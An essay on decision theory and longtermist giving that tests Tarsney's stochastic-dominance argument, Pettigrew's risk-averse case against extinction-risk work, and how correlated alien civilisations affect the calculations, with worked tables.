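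Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects to this permissiveness. On Sempere's reading, Tarsney has to leave the comparison undefined whenever neither option dominates, which Sempere calls absurd. In the subtitle, Sempere proposes using dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Someone who takes that view still maximises expected value below the threshold, so they have to accept the grant there too. The threshold matters to people who already doubt that expected value is always binding, because it marks where their caution can begin to make a difference.

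It also protects a cautious agent against Pascal's Mugging. Suppose her wallet contains $100, which would save 0.02 lives at $5,000 per life, and her background has an IQR of a billion. If she thinks the chance that the stranger will keep his promise is below about 2 × 10^-11, she may keep the wallet, however much he promises. Someone who maximises expected value can keep it only if her confidence in the promise shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows, which Tarsney finds hard to believe.

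The threshold is higher if she has to give up more and lower if her background is wider, unlike a fixed cut-off below which all probabilities are ignored. It also applies to the combined chance of all the good outcomes, so she can't evade it by dividing one likely success into a million unlikely ones.

Tarsney expects the more common complaint to be that dominance is too strict, because it may require people to accept gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing any good. He replies that the case against choosing dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots, so such a requirement would be a discovery, not a flaw in the theory. This reply works if the background uncertainty is wide enough. But a donor who finds the conclusion unbelievable can accept everything he says about dominance and still doubt his estimate of that uncertainty.

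### The threshold for $1 million

For a $1 million grant to dominate the charity's 200 lives, the background's width must reach 200 divided by the grant's chance of success.

| Chance that $1 million prevents a catastrophe | Implied cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point | IQR needed, by the rule s/p | IQR needed, exact Laplace figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | $10 billion | 2 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
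| 10^-10 | $100 trillion | 2 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| 2 × 10^-14 | $5 × 10^17 | 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| 10^-20 | $10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Tarsney's illustration falls between the first two rows. He compares saving 100 lives for certain with lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by 10^-9, and concludes that the second option is likely to dominate if the IQR is significantly greater than 10^11. He considers uncertainty that great quite plausible, "though perhaps not indisputable". If the reduction in risk were only 10^-30, the IQR would have to exceed 10^32, and he finds it more plausible that the donor may save the 100 lives instead.

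The size of the budget makes no difference if both options scale in proportion to it. A foundation with $1 billion has a thousand times the donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe, so 10^-10 becomes 10^-7, which sounds much less Pascalian. But the foundation also gives up 200,000 lives instead of 200. The ratio of lives given up to the chance of success is still 2 × 10^12, so pooling money cannot move a grant from below the threshold to above it.

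Returns are rarely proportional to spending. In GiveWell's illustration, the first $3 million of malaria nets saves 450 people, a quarter fewer than the 600 it would save if every million saved 200. If the grant's returns held steady over the same range, the necessary IQR would also fall by a quarter. Diminishing returns to the grant would raise it. Either correction is tiny compared with the differences between the table's rows.

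### How much risk does $1 million remove?

Nobody can measure p directly, because an existential catastrophe happens at most once and leaves no one to compare results. People have to estimate it from other guesses about how likely the catastrophe is, what share of that risk a large programme of work would remove, and how much the programme would cost. The second column of the table helps check the result, since most people find it easier to judge a price per percentage point than a probability like 10^-10.

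In the earlier AI illustration, $10 billion lowers a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, which gives a p of 10^-6 for $1 million. A more sceptical funder might put the risk at 1 per cent and think that $1 trillion of safety work would remove only a hundredth of it, which gives a p of 10^-10. Neither set of numbers is an estimate, but they show how moderate disagreements about each input can multiply into a 10,000-fold difference in p. The funder also has to consider what the *next* $1 million would achieve, which is less than the average if the best projects already have money, and could be negative if the work backfires.

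The funder doesn't need to believe that AI is very dangerous to put the chance of success above 10^-10. If she thinks the risk is 1 per cent, she only has to think that $1 trillion would remove more than a hundredth of it. She would have to be very pessimistic to get down to 10^-14. With the same 1 per cent risk, she would have to think that $1 trillion would remove less than a millionth of it.

Tarsney himself uses a figure close to that. His later paper addresses the "epistemic challenge" to longtermism, the worry that nobody can predict how to improve the far future. He compares granting $1 million to public health programmes in poor countries with granting it to work that reduces existential risk, such as research on pandemics. He assumes that the second grant lowers the risk by 2 × 10^-14. At that rate, lowering it by one percentage point would cost about 4,000 years of the world's current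 economic output.

The figure of 2 × 10^-14 is one of the assumptions Tarsney chose to be unfavourable to longtermism, to see whether the case for it would still hold. It isn't his best guess about AI safety or anything else. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the case for the longtermist grant becomes much more robust if the assumptions about tractability and future population are a little less conservative. Even with the cautious figures, the grant has the higher expected value if the yearly chance of events that would wipe out its effects is below about one in 7,400 (assuming humanity settles space) or one in 83 million (assuming it stays on Earth).

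Tarsney also assumes a slightly more cost-effective charity than the one in the running example. It saves a life for about $3,000, so $1 million saves 333 people, and the background's IQR would have to be about 1.7 × 10^16 instead of 10^16.

### How uncertain is the value of the universe?

Tarsney is confident that the IQR of our uncertainty about the value of the universe is at least on the order of a billion life equivalents, "and perhaps very much larger". This minimum is a judgement with no calculation behind it. An IQR of a billion would be enough for a grant with a one-in-a-million chance of success to beat the sure good, since that requires less than a third of a billion. A grant with a 10^-10 chance requires nearly 3 trillion. So for all but the most promising grants, the result depends on how far the true IQR exceeds a billion.

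One of his reasons is the number of past lives: roughly 10^11 humans and, going by present populations, more than 10^18 mammals and 10^21 vertebrates. Even the present populations are uncertain by several powers of ten, and nobody knows whether the average animal's life has been good or bad. This last uncertainty matters especially because it doesn't average out over many animals. If the IQR of a donor's estimate of the average vertebrate's lifetime welfare is just one hundred-thousandth of a happy human life, multiplying by 10^21 gives an IQR of 10^16 happy human lives. That would meet the requirement in the third row of the table without considering other planets.

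The obvious weakness is that this depends on how much animals matter. Most vertebrates that have ever lived were small, and many died soon after birth. If a donor is certain that fish and mice have no welfare, or that their welfare doesn't count, nearly all of this spread disappears. If she counts only humans, and her IQR for the value of the average past life is one life equivalent, her IQR for the total is about 10^11. She would still have to accept a grant with a one-in-a-million chance of success, but not one with a 10^-10 chance.

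Another reason is the size of the universe. Tarsney cites a cosmological estimate that the universe is at least about 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe, and he knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit. This is good evidence for fat tails, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence for a wide middle. If all degrees of curvature within a range are equally likely, as assumed earlier, the middle half of the distribution for a finite universe runs from about 1.5 to 8 times the smallest permitted volume, which is only a fivefold range. The extra volume also adds nothing to the uncertainty if nobody lives there.

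So a lot depends on life elsewhere. Nobody knows how many planets have inhabitants, and we know even less about how many beings live on each, especially where an advanced civilisation has arisen. But if our descendants could number 10^52, as Bostrom suggests, then a civilisation elsewhere could presumably grow to a similar size, and its lives might be good or bad. This gives longtermists a good reply to anyone who accepts Bostrom's numbers but doubts that the background is wide, because the optimism about technology behind those numbers also implies a wide background. Someone who believes that life is extraordinarily rare can resist this argument, but she then has to explain why it is so rare in a universe that may be infinite.

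Tarsney's remaining reason for uncertainty about the total is the choices that other people, and the donor herself, will make in future. If the results of these choices are independent, the uncertainty grows only with the square root of their number. If each choice typically moves the total by 100 lives, a million choices move it by about 100,000, and moving it by a billion would take 10^14 choices. Many future choices will share the same mistakes, so they aren't fully independent. The argument is useful for everyday decisions with small stakes, but it isn't much use for a grant with a 10^-10 chance of success.

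All of these reasons face a further difficulty, which the IQR can hide. When a donor averages the candidate accounts of the background, the accounts with the fattest tails have the most influence far from the centre, but near the centre the average resembles the narrowest account. A long shot has to do at least as well as the charity at every level, including near the centre.

Suppose the donor has 10 per cent credence in the view that only humans count and nobody lives elsewhere, and that on this view her background is the Laplace distribution with an IQR of 10^11. The most likely stretch of 200 lives then has a probability of about 1.4 × 10^-9 on this view, or 1.4 × 10^-10 when weighted by her credence. By the Necessity Theorem, a grant with a 10^-10 chance of success therefore cannot dominate the charity, however wide her background is on every other view. That grant could dominate only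 if her credence in the narrow view were below about 7 per cent. A grant with a 2 × 10^-14 chance of success could dominate only if her credence were below about one in 70,000. Tarsney's rule of thumb does not cover such cases, because it holds only if the peak density is no more than about four times the average density over the middle half.

A defender of the argument could object that much of this is uncertainty about which values are correct, and philosophers disagree about whether to treat that like uncertainty about facts. She could also say that nobody should hold a view on which the total is known so precisely. But the donor need only give a one-in-ten chance to a fairly ordinary view about what matters. Even if the donor is certain of that view, the one-in-a-million grant still beats the sure good, because its chance of success is hundreds of times the threshold.

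An infinite universe makes the calculation harder to interpret, because an infinite or undefined total has no interquartile range. Tarsney offers a partial solution. Suppose an agent thinks the universe is 45 per cent likely to be infinitely good, 45 per cent likely to be infinitely bad, and 10 per cent likely to be finite, and her choice cannot change these chances. Then one option dominates another exactly when it dominates in the finite case. She can therefore work out the threshold using only her uncertainty about finite universes, even if she is nearly sure that the universe is infinite.

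The drawback is that nothing the donor does matters if the universe is infinite, since adding 200 lives to infinity leaves infinity. Tarsney calls this way of representing infinite worlds "supremely unsatisfying". On a better theory, saving 200 people would improve an infinite world. But some theories allow comparisons only between infinite worlds that are alike apart from the effects of the choice. On those theories, the donor couldn't compare a good result in one possible universe with a bad result in a very different one, so uncertainty about the background would no longer affect how the grant compares with the charity. She would again face a choice between 200 lives and a long shot, with neither option dominating.

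Tarsney tentatively concludes that our background uncertainty is probably great enough that even an opponent of fanaticism must put existential risk first whenever it has the higher expected value. But he says this conclusion isn't very robust, and that other reasonable estimates could reverse it. He calls cases like his $1 million longtermist grant "borderline". With a 2 × 10^-14 chance of success, that seems, if anything, generous to the grant, since the donor has to be almost certain that no narrow view of the background is right. A funder who thinks $10 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk by one percentage point has a much stronger case, and can meet the threshold without deciding what a fish's life is worth.

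## What if the work backfires or the future it saves is bad?

So far we have assumed that the long shot either saves a vast future or does nothing. Real work on AI or extinction risk could turn out worse than doing nothing. A safety project might speed up the technology it was meant to control and so cause a catastrophe. Or it might succeed, and the future it saves might contain more misery than happiness.

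Causing a catastrophe is the easier problem for the argument. Suppose a grant has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and the future at stake is good. A donor who cares only about the value of the whole world can subtract one chance from the other. The grant makes the good future two in a million more likely, which improves her chances of reaching high totals and worsens none. She can then compare it with the malaria charity using the net figure. (A donor who would hate to be the cause of a catastrophe can't simply subtract, but hers is a different kind of caution.)

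If the rescued future might be terrible, subtraction no longer works, because the grant makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely.

### Pettigrew's case for extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, uses this possibility to argue that cautious longtermists should prefer humanity to end. His unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure, and he assumes that a year of the worst misery is as bad as that year is good. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful, painless extinction. The last two columns of the table show how much a donation changes each probability, in units of 10^-10.

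| Future | Value | Chance if she does nothing | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^-6 | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | 10^13 | about 0.999 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 10^-3 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^-9 | +1 | −2 |

In the long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The Happy Future Fund makes misery slightly more likely because it may make the future long without making it happy. Pettigrew adds that research into dangers can be dangerous, since people who work out the worst uses of AI in order to prevent them may show someone else how to carry them out.

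The Happy Future Fund adds 2 billion units of value in expectation. The Quiet End Foundation reduces expected value by only about 2,000 units, because it removes equal amounts of probability from the best and worst futures.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with Buchak's risk-weighted theory, using r(p) = p^1.5. This represents fairly mild caution. Someone this cautious values an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain. Yet this change reverses the ranking, putting the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

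The slope of r explains why, because it sets the weight of any small change in a probability. This agent is almost certain to avoid the miserable future, so a small change in its probability is multiplied by 1.5. She has only a one-in-a-million chance of the long happy future, so a small change in that probability is multiplied by 0.0015. The miserable future gets a thousand times as much weight, while the Happy Future Fund is only three times as likely to bring about the happy one.

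One response is that art, science and other achievements make the happy future better than its pleasures alone would, while nothing makes the miserable future correspondingly worse. With Pettigrew's numbers, this agent would prefer the Happy Future Fund to doing nothing only if the happy future were at least about 333 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

The model's assumption about how the donation moves the probabilities is weaker. The donation raises the chance of the miserable future by 10 per cent, but the chance of the happy one by only 0.03 per cent. If it instead took the same 6 × 10^-10 from extinction and shared it among the other three futures in proportion to their present chances, the agent would favour the Happy Future Fund, almost entirely because the middling future would become more likely. This doesn't refute Pettigrew, because even with proportional sharing his conclusion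 holds for some other inputs, such as chances of 10^-5 and 10^-7 for the happy and miserable futures and a value of only 10^11 for the middling one.

Pettigrew's target is the longtermist case for extinction-risk work, which has much the same form as his own argument. He is not advising anyone to fund extinction. He says he hopes the argument fails at some step, but he has not found one where it does.

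### Must a bold donor choose cautiously?

The argument so far applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by claiming that morality requires people to be risk-averse when their choices could seriously harm others. His example is a party of eight roped climbers. The leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to go on towards the summit or turn back, and she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though most of the party would accept the risk.

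Pettigrew concludes that when a choice could harm a group, we should combine its members' attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. Most people today are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too, so even a donor who is comfortable with risk would have to use a risk-averse rule when choosing for them. He builds on a principle of Buchak's, but she doesn't draw the same conclusion from it. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that we should prioritize averting extinction over improving present people's health, and present people's health over improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future.

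Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case, which is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

They also show that the principle can be impossible to follow when our choices determine who will exist. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first child would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Work on extinction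 risk affects who will exist on a far larger scale.

Mogensen (2022) questions in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* whether Pettigrew's rule respects people's risk attitudes at all. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. If both use the risk function r(p) = p², each values the toss at 2.75 and would refuse it. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. Pettigrew's rule applies their shared risk attitude to the total, so it favours the toss that both people reject.

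Pettigrew replied that we must justify to other people the risk function we use, not the choice we make with it. In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) answers with a case in which total welfare is the same whichever option we choose. Any other risk function would have permitted the same choice, so citing the group's shared function is a poor defence of overriding everyone's preference. The alternative is to assess each person's prospects separately, by her own attitude to risk. Mogensen argues that this does not work for people who exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others.

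These are strong replies to the claim that everyone must choose cautiously, but they don't help a donor who is herself cautious. For her, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that extinction is an odd way to avoid bad futures. If she can make a miserable future less likely by some amount, she does better to make a happy or middling future more likely by that amount than to make extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. They add that realistic ways of hastening extinction would be violent and could make a miserable future more likely.

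That seems a decisive objection to the Quiet End Foundation, but it gives this donor no reason to support the Happy Future Fund. She still ranks that fund below doing nothing, so she could reject extinction as a goal and still refuse to fund the work that prevents it.

### A condition for two-sided gambles

Pettigrew's agent ranks the four futures as if humanity were all there is. Suppose she also counts the rest of the universe. The background is everything of value apart from humanity's future. Suppose also that extinction counts as zero, and that the work has probability p of replacing it with a future worth +a and probability q of replacing it with one worth −b.

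The comparison of strips from the Basic Gamble applies here too, with a strip of width a just below each total and one of width b just above it. With a Laplace background of scale ρ, the hardest totals for the work are those far below the centre, where the density is higher in the upper strip. At those totals, and therefore at all of them, the work does at least as well as nothing if

p/q ≥ (e^(b/ρ) − 1) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

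This is a calculation from Tarsney's set-up. It reproduces his thresholds of 0.25226 and 0.0030 for the two-life and 2,000-life versions of that gamble.

When the good future is as good as the bad one is bad, the right-hand side simplifies to e^(a/ρ). The table compares this with a numerical calculation for a Cauchy background that has the same interquartile range.

| Stakes (a = b) | p/q needed, Laplace | p/q needed, Cauchy |
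|---|---|---|
| One tenth of ρ | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| Equal to ρ | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Ten times ρ | 22,000 | 61 |
| A hundred times ρ | 3 × 10^43 | about 800 |

Expected value favors the work whenever the good future is more likely than the bad one. For small stakes, the work dominates doing nothing at almost the same odds. Fatter tails slightly raise the odds needed when the stakes are small but greatly lower them when the stakes are large. With a Cauchy background, the odds needed eventually grow in proportion to the stakes instead of exponentially. With the still fatter tails that Tarsney derives from cosmology, they would grow only with the two-thirds power of the stakes.

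If the work could do harm, larger stakes make it harder to justify to a cautious donor, whereas a larger prize eventually just stopped helping when the long shot was harmless. Making only the good future better helps little. If the bad future is ten times ρ below zero and the background is Laplace, the odds of the good future over the bad one must still be about 22,000 to one, no matter how good the good future is.

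Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund offers three-to-one odds. If background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, the Fund dominates doing nothing when the distribution's interquartile range is at least 1.3 × 10^19 life-years, or about 1.8 × 10^17 lives of 70 years each. The Fund also dominates the Quiet End Foundation when the range is at least about 3.9 × 10^17 lives.

Less background uncertainty is enough for Pettigrew's own mildly cautious agent, who ranks the Happy Future Fund first of the three once the interquartile range passes about 10^17 lives. Enough background uncertainty can therefore answer his argument even if we accept his numbers and decision rule.

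### Is the background wide enough?

Pettigrew's long future is modest by longtermist standards, since nobody leaves Earth and it contains about 1.4 × 10^17 lives of 70 years. Tarsney's minimum for background uncertainty is an interquartile range of a billion life equivalents, which is about a hundred million times too narrow for Pettigrew's agent.

The range of 10^16 from past animals is still ten times too narrow for this agent. Past animals alone would be enough if the average vertebrate's lifetime welfare were uncertain by a few ten-thousandths of a happy human life. If Bostrom's 10^52 lives are at stake, in either direction, uncertainty about life on Earth is far too small, and the uncertainty has to come from life elsewhere.

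The donor with $1 million needs a much wider background distribution if her grant could lead to a bad future. When the grant had a one-in-a-million chance of doing good and no chance of doing harm, an interquartile range of just under 300 million lives was enough. If it also has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to a future as bad as the good one is good, with 10^17 lives at stake either way, the range needed rises to about 6 × 10^16 lives, roughly 200 million times as wide. A Cauchy background needs almost the same width. If only 10 billion lives were at stake in each direction, a range of about 6 billion would be enough.

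A larger possible future usually strengthens the longtermist case, but it makes this argument harder to establish. If a donor thinks the future could hold 10^52 lives, the work has a higher expected value, but she needs far wider uncertainty about the rest of the universe before she can conclude that a cautious person would be irrational to refuse to fund the work.

Her best reply is again that other civilisations could grow as large as ours. Suppose there were a hundred of them, each equally likely to turn out as well or as badly as ours might. If their outcomes were independent, their total value would have a standard deviation ten times the stakes on Earth. She needs a spread of roughly that size, but getting it depends on our own prospects telling us nothing about theirs.

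She may also, as before, have 10 per cent credence that only humans count and nobody lives elsewhere. Suppose that, on this view, her uncertainty about the background's value is far smaller than the stakes. Consider a total just below the narrow range of values the background could have. The bad future would always bring the world below that total, while the good future wouldn't help to reach it, because the background already exceeds it.

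If the background on her other views is a Laplace distribution ten times as wide as the stakes, measured by ρ, the odds must now be at least 3.3 to one instead of 1.1 to one. If it is a thousand times as wide, they must be about 220 to one. A wider background raises the required odds because it spreads the other views' probability so thinly that the narrow view dominates the comparison near its own band.

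However, this gap would matter only to a donor with an unusual kind of caution, who cared intensely about keeping the world above one particular total and hardly at all about the others. Pettigrew's agent isn't cautious in this way, and in the second of these cases she gives the bad future only about 1 per cent more weight than the good one. So strict dominance can fail even when ordinary caution has almost no effect on the choice.

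### What different kinds of work change

The probabilities p and q depend on which futures a project makes less likely and which ones it puts in their place.

| Work | Makes less likely | Makes more likely | How a terrible future could result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction, for example by pandemics | An empty Earth | Whatever futures would follow survival | Humanity survives into misery |
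| AI alignment | A future shaped by AI with the wrong goals | A future shaped by AI that does what people intend | The people in control intend something terrible |
| Preventing very bad futures | Lasting tyranny or mass suffering | Middling or good futures | The work backfires |

Preventing a pandemic mostly leads to the ordinary mixture of futures that follows survival. On Pettigrew's figures for a world in which the donor does nothing, a long happy future is a thousand times as likely as a long miserable one. At those odds, the interquartile range of the background uncertainty needs to be only about a fifth of the stakes if the background has a Laplace distribution, or about a ninetieth if it has a Cauchy distribution. A more pessimistic donor needs a much wider background. If she thinks survival is more likely to lead to a long miserable future than a long happy one, and that the miserable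 future would be as bad as the happy one would be good, no amount of background uncertainty will help, because the work then has a negative expected value.

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This work differs from preventing a pandemic because misaligned AI would not necessarily leave the universe empty. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. People might live on in bad conditions, or the AI systems might build a civilisation of their own.

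Successful alignment gains a − m, where a is the value of the future it makes possible and m is the value of the future that misaligned AI would produce. If m is negative, alignment prevents a bad future as well as securing a good one, and a cautious donor has more reason to support it. If AI systems can have good lives and would have them without us, m is positive and the gain is smaller. If m were greater than a, successful alignment would make the world worse.

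Alignment work carries a specific danger because an obedient AI serves whoever controls it. In Pettigrew's miserable future, most people are perhaps enslaved to serve a small oligarchy, and reliable AI could make such an oligarchy much harder to overthrow. A donor choosing between two alignment projects should therefore ask who would be able to use the results. A project that also prevents a small group from seizing control improves the odds p/q, which can matter more to a cautious donor than a slightly higher chance of technical success.

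In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and others argued that longtermists should put more effort into improving the future we get if we survive, relative to making survival more likely. Suppose, for example, that humanity has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, and that futures in which it survives achieve on average a quarter of their possible value. Making survival certain would then add about 6 per cent of the possible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add about 56 per cent. These figures compare only the room for improvement, and a given grant might still do more good by reducing extinction risk.

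Work that turns mediocre futures into good ones also avoids the two-sided problem. If it only moves probability to better outcomes, it dominates doing nothing, even without background uncertainty. The same is true of work that prevents very bad futures. Risk aversion seems to favor that work further, since a cautious agent puts extra weight on the worst outcomes.

Background uncertainty removes this advantage. The table shows the weight Pettigrew's agent gives each unit of expected value from a good future and from an equally large bad one. Someone who maximises expected value gives both a weight of one.

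| Scale ρ of the Laplace background | Weight on the good future | Weight on the bad future |
|---|---|---|
| No background, Pettigrew's case | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| One tenth of the stakes | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| Equal to the stakes | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Ten times the stakes | 0.985 | 1.015 |

When the background uncertainty is ten times as wide as the stakes, the thousandfold difference in weight shrinks to 3 per cent. Caution then gives her little reason to call the Happy Future Fund reckless or to put worst-case work ahead of it. She has to choose between them by how likely each future is, how good or bad it would be, and how much a grant could change.

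She may still think that suffering matters more than happiness, but this is a view about value rather than an attitude to risk. An example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh shows that the two can favour different choices. Two planets share the same fate, with a 30 per cent chance that both become dystopias and a 70 per cent chance that both become utopias. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a 50 per cent chance of technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting would halve the chance of a dystopia there, as someone trying to prevent suffering would want. But if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, an agent with r(p) = p² scores ending humanity now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, so she prefers to end it now.

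If a donor thinks a year of agony is ten times as bad as a year of bliss is good, that belief makes b itself ten times larger. She therefore still has reason to put worst-case work first, however wide the background uncertainty is.

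## What if humanity's prospects are linked to those of life elsewhere?

The donor's best answer to the risk of a terrible future was that other civilisations could grow as large as ours, which would make her background very wide. That answer assumes their prospects are independent of ours, as do Tarsney's theorem and the economists' version in *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020). If the same unknown facts determine how well every civilisation turns out, the rest of the universe will tend to be going badly in the cases where saving humanity is a mistake.

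### What could link our future to theirs?

Nobody knows what a mind needs to be conscious. If most of our descendants would be minds running on computers, and such minds feel nothing, then our future is worth far less than it seems, and so is the future of every alien civilisation that took the same path. This link affects how much a saved future is worth, but it doesn't turn a good future into a bad one. Anyone who prefers more value to less will still choose a payoff that is never negative over no payoff, whatever the payoff is linked to.

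A link through the quality of life could weaken the argument more. Perhaps whoever gains control of an advanced civilisation usually abuses that power, or perhaps minds can suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. Either would probably be true here as well as elsewhere, so learning that life goes badly in other civilisations should make us more pessimistic about our own.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* assesses how strong this link is likely to be by starting from the principle of mediocrity. Under this principle, we should assume that our space-faring descendants would produce about as much value as anyone else's, unless we have information that sets humanity apart. We would have to find that humanity is very unusual before moving far from that assumption.

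Two civilisations can have the same expected value without being linked, just as two fair coins have equal chances of heads but land independently. But if two coins come from a factory that may be making biased ones, seeing the first land heads makes heads more likely on the second. Our uncertainty about civilisations is more like our uncertainty about the factory's coins, because we don't know how often civilisations go well.

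AI alignment may also be about equally difficult everywhere, but the direction of this link is less clear. If alignment is easy, most civilisations manage it and a grant here changes little. If it is practically impossible, most lose control of their AI systems and a grant still achieves little. The grant matters most somewhere in between, so its value doesn't simply rise or fall with how well civilisations fare elsewhere.

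A link between the quality of alien lives and the quality of our descendants' lives is a problem for Tarsney's argument. Much of the uncertainty about background value comes from not knowing how well alien lives go, and our descendants may share whatever makes those lives good or bad. The objection applies less to uncertainty about past animals, because how they lived is weak evidence of how our descendants would live, but that uncertainty is too small compared with the value at stake in a future of 10^52 lives.

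### The value of a linked gamble

Take again the agent who scores the world's total value by a smooth curve u. Let B be the background and X the payoff of her choice, and suppose X is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Choosing X raises her average score by about

E[u′(B) × X] = E[u′(B)] × E[X] + Cov(u′(B), X).

The slope u′(B) is how much one more unit of value counts for her when the background is B. The covariance, Cov, is positive if X tends to be high when that slope is high, and negative if X tends to be low then. Dividing by the average slope, which is the same for every option, puts the result back into units of value:

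worth of X to her ≈ E[X] + Cov(u′(B), X) / E[u′(B)].

The first term is the expected value. The second adjusts for whether the payoff comes in good worlds or bad ones. A risk-averse agent's utility curve is steeper in bad worlds, so a gamble is worth less to her if it does well when everything else does well, and more if it does well when everything else does badly. People buy fire insurance, which loses them money on average, because it pays out when they are otherwise badly off. If X and B are independent, the covariance is zero and only the expected value remains.

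Here is an example in which a single unknown fact decides whether civilisations everywhere, including ours, turn out well.

| | Good universe | Bad universe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of a saved human future | +10 | −10 |
| How much one more unit counts for her | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution to expected value | +6 | −4 |
| Contribution to her score | +6 | −8 |

Saving humanity has an expected value of +2, but the risk-averse agent's sum is −2. In the formula, the average slope is 1.4 and the covariance is −4.8. Dividing the covariance by the slope gives about −3.4, so the gamble is worth about 2 − 3.4 = −1.4 units to her. If a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, its expected value and its worth to her are both a million times smaller, but their signs stay the same.

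Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it. The claim in their title concerns only the first term of the formula, so an agent could agree with them completely and still refuse the grant because of the second term.

The table assumes a perfect link, which is surely too strong. Suppose instead that the shared fact determines our future with probability λ, and that otherwise our future has an independent 60 per cent chance of being good. Her sum is then 2.8 − 4.8λ, so she refuses only if λ is above about 0.58. With a weaker link she still accepts, though the grant is worth less to her than its expected value.

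### Why a bigger universe may not help

In the independent case, a wider background helped because it made the curve practically straight over the range of the payoff. The covariance depends instead on how much the slope differs between possible universes. A square-root donor gives a unit twice the weight in the bad universe if that universe is worth a quarter as much as the good one. If both universes are worth a million times more, each slope falls by a factor of a thousand, so one is still twice the other and the penalty is unchanged.

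The penalty shrinks if her curve is nearly straight across the full range of the background, or if growth adds value she is sure of, which makes the proportional difference between the good and bad universes smaller. A large universe doesn't guarantee either condition.

Buchak's theory gives an even clearer result. If every good universe is worth more than every bad one, Pettigrew's mildly cautious agent, with r(p) = p^1.5, multiplies payoffs in the good universes by about 0.77 and payoffs in the bad ones by about 1.34, so her score in the example is −0.7. The weights depend only on how the possible universes rank, and making them all larger doesn't change the ranking. A wide independent background was enough to persuade this agent in Pettigrew's case, but it can't do so here.

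Having more civilisations can even make matters worse, because the shared part of the uncertainty grows in proportion to their number, while the independent part grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the correlation between any two civilisations' values is only 0.01. With a hundred civilisations, the two parts contribute about equally to the spread of the total. With a million, the shared part is about a hundred times larger.

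If humanity's prospects are linked to those of life elsewhere, saving humanity dominates doing nothing only if the agent would never expect it to do harm, whatever she learned about the rest of the universe. She can test this by asking whether she would still want humanity to survive if she discovered that life nearly everywhere else was miserable. The condition arises because, for small payoffs, choosing X changes the chance of reaching a total t by roughly the background's density at t, multiplied by the expected value of X *given* that the background is worth t.

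Some links pass the test. Suppose the shared fact moves the centre of the background up or down, and everything else adds an independent amount with a Laplace distribution. With the same 60 per cent chance of a good universe, saving humanity still dominates if the gap between the two centres is less than about 30 per cent of that distribution's interquartile range. If the gap is wider, a very low total is such strong evidence of a bad universe that she would expect a bad human future too.

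If the grant dominates on every possible shared fact, it also dominates overall. But in the example the grant is plainly bad in the bad universe, so considering each fact separately leaves her with one case for the grant and one against, and she still has to decide how to weigh them.

### When survival matters most in an empty universe

Life elsewhere could also make our survival matter less. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* observes that most arguments for caring about humanity's extinction implicitly assume that the universe would be morally empty without us. If there is alien life nearby, another civilisation might fill the space we left, and much of what our descendants gained by expanding would be that civilisation's loss, so our survival would matter most in cases where nobody else could take our place.

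In the revised example, there is a 0.6 probability that the universe is full of flourishing civilisations, in which case a saved human future adds only 1 unit of value. There is a 0.4 probability that it is nearly empty and a saved future adds 10. As before, the risk-averse agent gives an extra unit twice as much weight in the nearly empty universe. The grant's expected value is 4.6, but it is worth about 6.1 to this agent, so risk aversion now favours saving humanity.

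*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* emphasises that neighbouring civilisations also lower the first term. If they would do about as well as ours with the same resources, preventing extinction is much less valuable than it looks. Riche, who has discussed these arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that they would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, unless the universe is more crowded than current best guesses suggest. A factor of ten is small compared with the disagreement over how much risk $1 million removes.

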